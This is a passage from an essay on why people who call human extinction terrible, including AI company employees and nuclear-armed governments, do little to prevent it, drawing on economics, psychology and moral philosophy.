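| 10% growth and no extinction risk | 11% |

When the three economists first made the argument in early 2023, American 30-year bonds paid roughly 1.5% above inflation. They concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction within about 30 years.

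The argument is strongest against the larger expectations in the table. Bond prices like those would be very hard to explain if most investors expected 10% growth or a 50% chance of extinction within a decade. But a 10% risk of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to interest rates, and inflation, government borrowing and central banks can easily move rates by that much. A low rate therefore doesn't rule out widespread belief in a risk of that size.

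Investors who believe in the danger may also have trouble betting on it. Nobody can collect winnings after extinction, so the direct way to gain is to borrow money and spend it beforehand. Most people can't borrow much for 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that an investor could bet against long-term bonds and profit as soon as others shared her fears and rates rose. She would have to predict when other people would change their minds, as well as being right about AI.

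### Governments and nuclear war

Governments with nuclear weapons can't easily say, as ordinary people can, that nothing they do will prevent a nuclear war. Yet Rendall argues that they have repeatedly failed to act. He calls nuclear war a "predictable surprise", a disaster that leaders have enough information to foresee but don't prepare for. Leaders express hopes for disarmament, he writes, but few have faced up to the changes in international politics it would require. They haven't even taken smaller steps, such as removing their weapons from high alert. His main exception is the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who approached the West partly because he feared nuclear war.

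Rendall thinks the yearly risk of war is closer to one in 100 than to one in a million. At 1% a year, the chance of war during a four-year term is about 4%, so a leader who does nothing will probably leave office before a war starts. Over 70 years the chance is about 50%. If the risk stays the same, war is almost certain eventually, though Rendall allows that new technology or lasting peace might reduce the risk fast enough to change that.

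Rendall compares nuclear deterrence with burning fossil fuels, because its benefits come early and most of its expected harms come later. The countries that have the weapons gain status at once, and perhaps protection from conventional war. If nuclear war comes in a later century, people not yet born will suffer most of the damage. Each generation until the one that has the war might therefore correctly judge that deterrence is good for itself. On this explanation, leaders may believe in the danger but give future people much less weight than present ones.

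This argument assumes that keeping nuclear weapons is more dangerous in the long run than giving them up, which defenders of deterrence deny. Rendall reports that Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons. In a British study from the 1980s, many people thought nuclear war probable in the long run but considered deterrence the best available way to delay it. A government that refuses to disarm may therefore be acting on its fear of nuclear war. That fear is a weaker defence for refusing steps that would leave deterrence in place, such as lowering the alert level, although governments can argue about the risks of those too.

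Countries without nuclear weapons have been more willing to act. According to Mian (2026), the 95 states that have signed a treaty banning the weapons have called for "immediate and decisive action". The UN General Assembly has also voted by a large majority for a study of the effects of nuclear war, the first since the 1980s. But a study requires little of the states that voted for it, and the states that signed the treaty had no nuclear weapons to give up.

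### Staff who think AI could kill everyone

Some employees of AI companies say that the technology they are building could cause extinction. Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him publicly and stayed in his job. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

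Other estimates are higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave a 70% chance within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people suspected a publicity stunt because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. Others may wonder how anyone who believed that estimate could go to work the next day.

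The employees' main reason for staying is that they can do more good inside the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in the week of the dispute. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Someone who fears that outcome could reasonably want a vote on what the company does.

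Another answer is that if one researcher leaves, the company will hire another, who may care less about safety. Anthropic has long made a similar argument for its own existence, that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety should be among those building it. Irving thinks the companies overestimate how close their situation is to a pure coordination problem, and says they could stop on their own. Some employees also expect great benefits from AI, such as cures for diseases. Jones's model of growth and extinction shows how such benefits can justify a large risk if extinction counts as a finite loss, particularly if the benefits include longer lives.

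We can put the argument from influence in the terms of the technology example. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that she lowers this by one in a million by staying in her job. If D is 10 million units, staying is worth 10 units, or ten centuries of human life at its present level. If her work instead speeds up dangerous systems and raises the risk by two in a million, staying loses 20 units and she should leave. Both calculations depend on how much she changes the risk, not on the 10%, and two people who agree about the danger can disagree about how much she changes it. She should also stay in the first case and leave in the second under the lexical valuation, and under the infinite valuation if we compare the added risks.

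Staying therefore doesn't prove that she is unconcerned or insincere, but it doesn't prove her concern either, because AI companies pay well and people easily believe that a job they enjoy is also good for the world. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encourages people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her.

The kind of work someone does is better evidence. A researcher who looks for ways to control AI can more easily argue that her work reduces the risk than someone who makes the systems more capable. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so the argument from influence was harder for him to make. Knowing what would make an employee resign would also help. Nanda has named a condition, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had been met.

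Nobody knows how many employees share these views. Nanda, Irving and Phuong gave interviews to the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts. Safety team members are overrepresented, and Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. The interview series also includes Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

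Coxon's account suggests that people can feel either less or more concern than they state. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". At Anthropic, he said, people understood the stakes but were locked in a race. He also said that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people "express fear privately". This is one former employee's account, and outsiders cannot check what he heard in private.

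## Why agreement may fail to move people

Suppose a woman says that human extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. A charity offers her a project that would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion for $100. She could easily afford it, but she keeps the money. There are several possible explanations, and they differ on what would lead her to pay and on how she would vote if her government proposed a tax to fund such projects:

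| Why she keeps the money | What would lead her to pay | Her vote on the tax |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't value survival that highly | A change in her values | Against |
| She does, but the thought doesn't motivate her | A vivid reminder, or a payment that starts automatically | For |
| She doubts that the project works | Evidence that it does | Against, until she sees the evidence |
| She cares mainly about her own safety, and $100 buys her very little of it | A deal in which many others pay too | For |

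Her refusal alone can't show which explanation is right, because she keeps the money in all four cases.

### What keeping $100 implies

On the revealed preference theory, her choice shows how much she values survival. Let D be the cost of extinction to her in dollars. Lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth a billionth of D, and she doesn't think that is worth $100, so

D ÷ 1,000,000,000 < $100, which means D < $100 billion

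That is about $12 for each of the 8.2 billion people alive, even if future people count for nothing. American agencies value a statistical life at $7 million or more. She should have paid if she held the infinite or the lexical valuation.

However, she may doubt that the project works. If she gives it a 1% chance of doing what the charity claims, the expected cut in risk is one in 100 billion. Her refusal then implies only that D is below $10 trillion, or about $1,200 per person. If she thinks the project is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, her refusal puts no limit on D. Such doubts are reasonable, since nobody can observe a one-in-a-billion fall in risk. But under the infinite and lexical valuations, she should pay even for a 1% chance of success, unless she has a better way to reduce the risk, in which case she should spend the $100 on that.

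She may also care much less about strangers than about herself. At $7 million a life, cutting the risk by one in a billion is worth about $57 million to everyone alive, but less than one cent of that is for her own safety. She will keep the $100 if she gives a stranger's safety less than about 1/570,000 of the weight she gives her own. She could still sincerely call extinction a terrible loss for the world, because what she would pay depends on both how bad she thinks it is and how much she cares. This defence fails if the loss is infinite, because even a tiny fraction of infinity is infinite, as Ng's paradox of partial concern shows.

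Finally, she may expect somebody else to pay. If a foundation will cover whatever the charity fails to raise, her $100 saves the foundation $100 and leaves the risk unchanged, so her refusal is consistent with any valuation of extinction.

The inference therefore works only for someone who believes her own payment would lower the risk. A researcher could learn more by asking her to choose between policies that cost her nothing, since limited altruism would then matter much less.

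### Imagining what people can cause

The philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner Günther Anders thought that people could accept the danger of extinction and still be unable to feel it. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he argued that our fear was "by far too small" and that people had built weapons whose effects they couldn't imagine. He wrote that we can mourn one murder victim but not a million.

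Anders went further in *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (1957). He thought we can at best repent the murder of one person and perhaps imagine the murder of ten, but that killing a hundred thousand causes no difficulty at all. Horror and guilt normally hold a killer back, so if they fail when there are too many victims to imagine, people are least restrained from committing the worst acts. Slovic's idea of psychophysical numbing is similar, though Anders was as interested in the people who cause the deaths as in those who hear about them.

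Anders also described people trying to feel enough fear. They may panic for a moment, but the realisation that they can't respond adequately overwhelms them, and they soon return to ordinary life, ashamed or relieved. If he was right, urging people to imagine extinction could make some of them less likely to act. An experiment could test this by comparing people who tried to imagine it with people who only read the facts.

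Anders's other explanation is specialisation. People with specialised jobs learn not to interfere in other people's fields, and they treat nuclear weapons as the business of politicians and generals. According to Anders, people who believe they aren't allowed to interfere soon conclude that they don't need to, and so they don't feel afraid. He replied that everyone is equally incompetent where the end of the world is at stake. That is an exaggeration, since some people know far more than others about how missile warning systems fail. But his point holds for the question of how much risk to accept, which no technical training can answer.

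In his main book, published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*, Anders called the difference between what people can make and what they can imagine or feel the "Promethean gap". He claimed that nobody is immune to it, whatever their rank. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from a Marxist standpoint that blaming a failing shared by all humans hides the conflict between classes and leaves it unclear who would resist. A limit that everyone shares also can't explain why some people spend their careers trying to prevent extinction while others who agree with them do nothing. Anders thought people could train their moral imagination, so perhaps some have trained theirs more, but he admitted that our capacity for feeling might be fixed.

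### Belief without the matching reactions

In 2007 a glass walkway opened 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Some visitors were terrified when they stepped onto it, though they wouldn't have stepped on if they had thought it might break. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, says they believed the walkway was safe but had an "alief" that it wasn't. An alief is an automatic bundle of associations that includes how things appear, a feeling and an urge to act. Here it was roughly the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to get off. The visitors hadn't forgotten that the glass was solid or begun to doubt it, and they weren't deceiving themselves or anyone else.

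Someone who believes extinction is a serious danger may be in the opposite position to the visitors, who knew they were safe but saw a cliff. She thinks she is in danger but sees open shops and a bus arriving on time, so her automatic reactions are calm. This could explain why people who give extinction a high probability don't feel frightened.

Alief is a poorer explanation of why people who agree don't act. Many of the frightened visitors still walked to the middle of the glass, because their belief that it was safe guided their deliberate actions. Similarly, a calm street doesn't stop anyone from filling in a donation form. Some philosophers also doubt that alief is a distinct mental state and think the word covers several familiar ones.

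Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, rejects the sharp line between belief and automatic reaction. He thinks believing something involves a cluster of tendencies, including what someone says, concludes, feels and does. His example is Kaipeng, who accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad and sincerely repeats them, but trembles on the battlefield and takes care to stay alive. Schwitzgebel also uses himself as an example. He says his family matters more than his work, but he leaves home early, returns late, and takes more pleasure in his growing reputation than in his son's success at school. He thinks it isn't quite right to say that people in such cases hold the belief, or that they lack it.

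On this view, there may be no yes-or-no answer to whether the woman who kept her $100 really thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome. A description of what she does in different circumstances is more accurate. She might defend the claim in an argument, give it the highest rating in a survey, and never think of it when planning her year. The first two explanations in the table are then the ends of a range, and many people may fall between them.

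Schwitzgebel argues against Gendler that habits often respond to evidence, while considered opinions often don't. When he parks in a different place, he soon takes the new route by habit, but people can defend a political opinion for years against good evidence. He also thinks her view makes it too easy to feel satisfied with ourselves, because we could claim to have the right beliefs as soon as we reached the right conclusions.

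He allows for excuses. Someone who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn a skater because the sun kept her from seeing him, and we wouldn't conclude that she thinks the ice is safe. Someone who doubts a charity's claims can likewise refuse to donate and still believe what she says about extinction. But excuses must have a limit, or we could use them to defend any claim about what a person believes. They become less convincing if she has a new one every time she could act.

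### Distance in time and the gut

According to construal-level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, affects strangers, or is unlikely to happen. Someone who plans to learn a language next year may think about getting to know another culture, then about memorising verbs when it is time to study. Trope and Liberman found that people care more about how desirable a result is when choosing for the distant future, and more about how easy it is to achieve when choosing for the near future.

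For most people, extinction is distant in several of these ways. The theory predicts that they will readily agree that preventing it is important but turn down a dull task today that would help. It also predicts that the woman would be more willing to promise $100 for next year than to give it now. That result wouldn't prove the theory, since impatience also leads people to put off many payments and other burdens.

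The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described his own detachment of this kind in a 2023 essay on AI risk. He could picture burnt cities when he thought about nuclear war, but he had no clear picture of how AI might kill people. When he asked a colleague how to imagine it, the colleague answered "whirling knives". He says he was convinced intellectually but not in his gut, even though he took the danger seriously enough to work on it.

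Carlsmith at first took this as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He later gave his gut feelings less weight, partly because people are so bad at anticipating war and death at a gut level. Soldiers have gone to war knowing that friends would die and still been shocked when it happened. Everyone knows they will die, but a terminal diagnosis can still come as a surprise.

He also found a way to check whether someone's present lack of fear is consistent with what she expects. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a future AI model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her estimate today should be

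0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But while the model is still far off, she may imagine that seeing it would raise her estimate to only 20%, which makes her present estimate 18%. When the model arrives, she jumps to 50%, although she has learned little that she didn't already expect. Carlsmith thinks he made this kind of mistake himself. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These estimates imply a risk of only about 8% if people did build it. He realised that if he were facing such a system, he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

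The fear people feel when a danger seems close can also be mistaken, as when someone with a phobia of flying boards a plane. And Carlsmith calculated how likely the danger is, not how bad extinction would be. He may have felt little fear because, at a gut level, he doubted the danger, even though he never doubted that the end of humanity would be terrible. The woman who kept her $100 might be like him. If so, evidence about the probability would change her behaviour more than an argument about the value of the future.

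### Whether moral judgement has to motivate

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He thought that reason never moves anyone to act without a desire or some other feeling. Philosophers still disagree about how this applies to moral judgements. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something must, at least if she is rational, have some motivation to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a desire to be a good person, which she might lack.

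Michael Smith, an internalist, pointed out that when good people change their minds about which party they ought to vote for, their motivation reliably changes too. An externalist can reply that this is because good people want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Externalists also point to people with depression, who may keep all their moral opinions but lose any urge to act on them.

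Even if internalism is true, people who call extinction terrible and do nothing needn't be insincere or irrational. Saying that an outcome would be terrible is different from judging that one ought to spend $100 on preventing it. Most internalists also hold that such a judgment requires only some motivation to act, which a stronger wish for a good dinner could outweigh. A counterexample would be someone who judges that she ought to pay, can easily do so, and has no inclination to, but a record of who donated can't identify such a person.

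The dispute matters more for the lexical valuation. An internalist might hold that a rational person's motivation must be as strong as she judges her reasons to be. On that view, anyone who sincerely put survival above everything else but still bought the dinner would be irrational, even if she felt some wish to donate. An externalist could say that she fully accepts the lexical valuation but cares more about dinner.

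### Extinction risk and impatience

The woman may also have good reasons for not acting. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that believing in a high risk of extinction makes people value the future less, and so gives them less reason to invest in protecting it.

Their model has two dangers. Each year, a person has a probability m of dying while humanity goes on, and humanity has a probability M of going extinct. A selfish person benefits from consumption t years from now only if she is still alive, so her expected utility is

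EU = Σ (1 − m)ᵗ (1 − M)ᵗ u(cₜ)

where u(cₜ) is the utility of what she consumes in year t. The two dangers have the same effect, because she will be dead either way. Her discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value for her, is roughly m + M.

Now suppose that she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and that births in her family exactly replace deaths. If she dies, somebody else in the family will enjoy the benefit. Only extinction can prevent that, so

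EV = Σ (1 − M)ᵗ u(cₜ)

and the discount rate is just M. Having children protects the family against the death of one member but not against the death of everyone. A planner who cares about a whole population of constant size discounts the distant future at the same rate.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a "selfish gene". A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so a birth doesn't fully make up for a death. The future then loses value each year by a factor of

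(1 − M) × (1 − m)^(1−α)

where α is between 0 and 1 and is lower when less of the genetic code survives from one generation to the next.

M reduces the value of the future in all these cases. How much this matters for prevention depends on who is deciding. Let m be 1.25%, which gives a life expectancy of about 80 years, and let α be one half. If every year of life is equally good, the future is worth the following number of years:

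| Who decides | If M is 0.01% a year | If M is 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| A selfish individual | 79 | 45 |
| A selfish gene | 157 | 62 |
| A family of constant size | 10,000 | 100 |

A project that lowers this year's extinction risk by one in a million is worth a millionth of the figure in the table. If people come to believe that M is 1% instead of 0.01%, the project's value falls by 99% for the family but by only 44% for the selfish individual, because her own death would limit her future anyway. The family has more reason to pay for the project than she does at either value of M.

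Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent extinction. But their model holds the yearly risk of extinction, M, fixed, so they infer this from the discount rate instead of calculating what prevention is worth. The result changes if the project removes a share of the risk instead of a fixed amount. Removing a tenth of this year's risk is worth a tenth of a year to the family whatever M is, as in Thorstad's model of constant risk. For the selfish individual, the same reduction is worth about seven hours of life when M is 0.01% and about 16 days when M is 1%, so a greater threat gives her a stronger incentive to prevent extinction.

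Growiec and Prettner allow an exception for cases in which people believe a measure would lower the risk. This exception is large, since people considering paying for prevention usually think it has some chance of working.

The effect is also too small to explain most people's inaction. In Coleman's survey, the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, or about 0.05% a year. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted future benefits by an average of about 33% a year, and they note that models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Adding 0.05 percentage points hardly changes either rate. Their argument applies better to people who expect extinction within a decade or two, and the studies of saving during the Cold War give some evidence that such fears make people spend sooner.

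Impatience doesn't usually remove the reason to pay either. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the same two economists found that a benevolent planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid extinction risk, even if the rate of risk could never exceed 0.000001, though an impatient planner would give up less.

### Leaving it to others

Human survival is what economists call a public good. Everyone benefits from it, including people who don't pay, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Suppose a million people each pay $100, and each payment lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion, for a total of 0.1 percentage points. At $7 million a life, this total reduction is worth $7,000 to each of them for her own safety alone. But each person's own $100 buys her less than one cent of that, and she gets the rest from the others' payments whether she pays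 or not. A self-interested person therefore keeps her money. If everyone does the same, they all miss a benefit worth 70 times its cost.

Countries have the same problem when they decide how much to spend on preventing pandemics or asteroid impacts. The problem is worse between generations, because the people who would benefit most from humanity's survival haven't been born and can't contribute.

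Taxes and treaties can solve the free-rider problem among living people by making others contribute too. If free-riding explains why people do so little to prevent extinction, we would expect them to support public action while doing nothing themselves. Americans in the 1980s fit this fairly well, since most of them supported a nuclear freeze but few campaigned for one.

The wish to let others pay can't explain why the Americans who ranked public issues for Coleman and colleagues put extinction near the bottom, since ranking it higher would have required no sacrifice. They may have doubted that governments could reduce the risk, or thought other problems were more urgent.

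The public-goods explanation also assumes that people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. A person who valued a stranger's safety as much as her own would see that her $100 buys about $57 million of safety for others. She should pay whether or not anyone else does, provided her payment lowers the risk. Most people wouldn't claim to be that impartial, so the explanation may be right for them, but someone who does claim to be can't use it as an excuse for not paying.

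### Whether the gap counts against the valuation

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that weak feelings about extinction are a mistake to correct. In a 2008 book chapter on cognitive biases, he wrote that people switch to a different way of thinking when they hear about the end of humanity, so someone who would never hurt a child may say that perhaps our species doesn't deserve to survive. Nobody can feel a billion times as much grief for a billion deaths as for one, so he recommends relying on arithmetic when the numbers are too large for our feelings.

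Someone could instead take the lack of feeling as evidence that extinction isn't so bad. It would be good evidence if people felt much more whenever the stakes were higher. But scope insensitivity suggests that they would feel little in either case. Suppose that 90% of people would feel little if extinction were only moderately bad, and 85% would feel little if it were enormously bad. Someone who began by thinking these possibilities equally likely, and then learned that a randomly chosen person felt little, should put the chance that extinction is only moderately bad at

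0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.85) ≈ 51%

These percentages are invented, but any two that are close together lead to the same conclusion. People also feel little when millions of strangers die in distant wars, but few would conclude from this that those deaths hardly matter.

Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't cover every refusal. The lexical valuation implies that we should give up concert halls if the money could lower the risk of extinction by one in a trillion. Most people reject this even after they have understood the numbers and thought about them calmly, so their refusal isn't a failure of imagination. They would probably reject it even if someone else were paying. Their refusal is good evidence that they don't hold the lexical valuation. It is also some evidence against the valuation itself, at least for anyone who thinks that considered judgements about cases should count in ethics. The same objection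 applies to the arguments for the infinite valuation, which also imply that we should never accept any extra risk of extinction in exchange for ordinary goods.

People's behaviour is weaker evidence against a large finite valuation than against an infinite or lexical one. A person can think that extinction would be a loss of 10 million units and still keep $100 rather than give it to a project meant to prevent extinction, because she doubts that the project works or cares less about strangers than about herself. Even without such a reason, she may just be failing to live up to her values, like a father who spends too much time at work. That failure would give us no reason to think the valuation is wrong.

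Discomfort with an argument for extreme sacrifice may still be worth examining, because, as Carlsmith warns, people who tell others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past important defences. A person who feels that such an argument must have gone wrong should look for the faulty step. If she finds one, such as an unsupported estimate of how many people will ever live, she should change her mind because of that fault. If she looks carefully and finds none, the feeling alone is a weak reason to reject the conclusion.

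### Acting without strong feeling

Anders told his readers to "have the courage to be afraid" and to make themselves feel as much fear as the danger warranted. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes this fear as rational and a guide to action. If he was right that such fear is necessary, few people will ever do much about extinction.

But people often act steadily against dangers they rarely think about. They pay for fire insurance and fasten their seat belts without picturing flames or a crash. In 1759 Adam Smith imagined a European who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day, but would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Smith was still sure that the man wouldn't let all those people die to save his finger. He thought sympathy was far too weak to stop the man, but that reason and conscience would.

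Strong fear can also make it harder to act. Carlsmith doubts that making the horror more vivid always helps, and he treats staying motivated and avoiding depression as a separate skill. He also notes how quickly people get used to things, which is a problem for a plan that depends on fear, because the danger will last. Anders pointed out that people would still know how to build nuclear weapons after destroying them all, so humanity would have to keep deciding not to use them for as long as it existed. He wanted the fear to last just as long, but nobody has shown that people can stay afraid for decades.

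Habits and rules may be more reliable. Gendler sets her watch five minutes fast, and seeing the later time makes her hurry even though she knows it is wrong. Similarly, someone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction can set up a monthly donation that doesn't depend on how she feels each month. Growiec and Prettner recommend binding treaties and other institutions that would make societies act with more foresight than their members usually do.

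Fear may matter more for creating those institutions than for running them. Gorbachev approached the West partly because he feared nuclear war, but the inspectors who later checked that both sides were destroying their missiles could do their job without sharing that fear.
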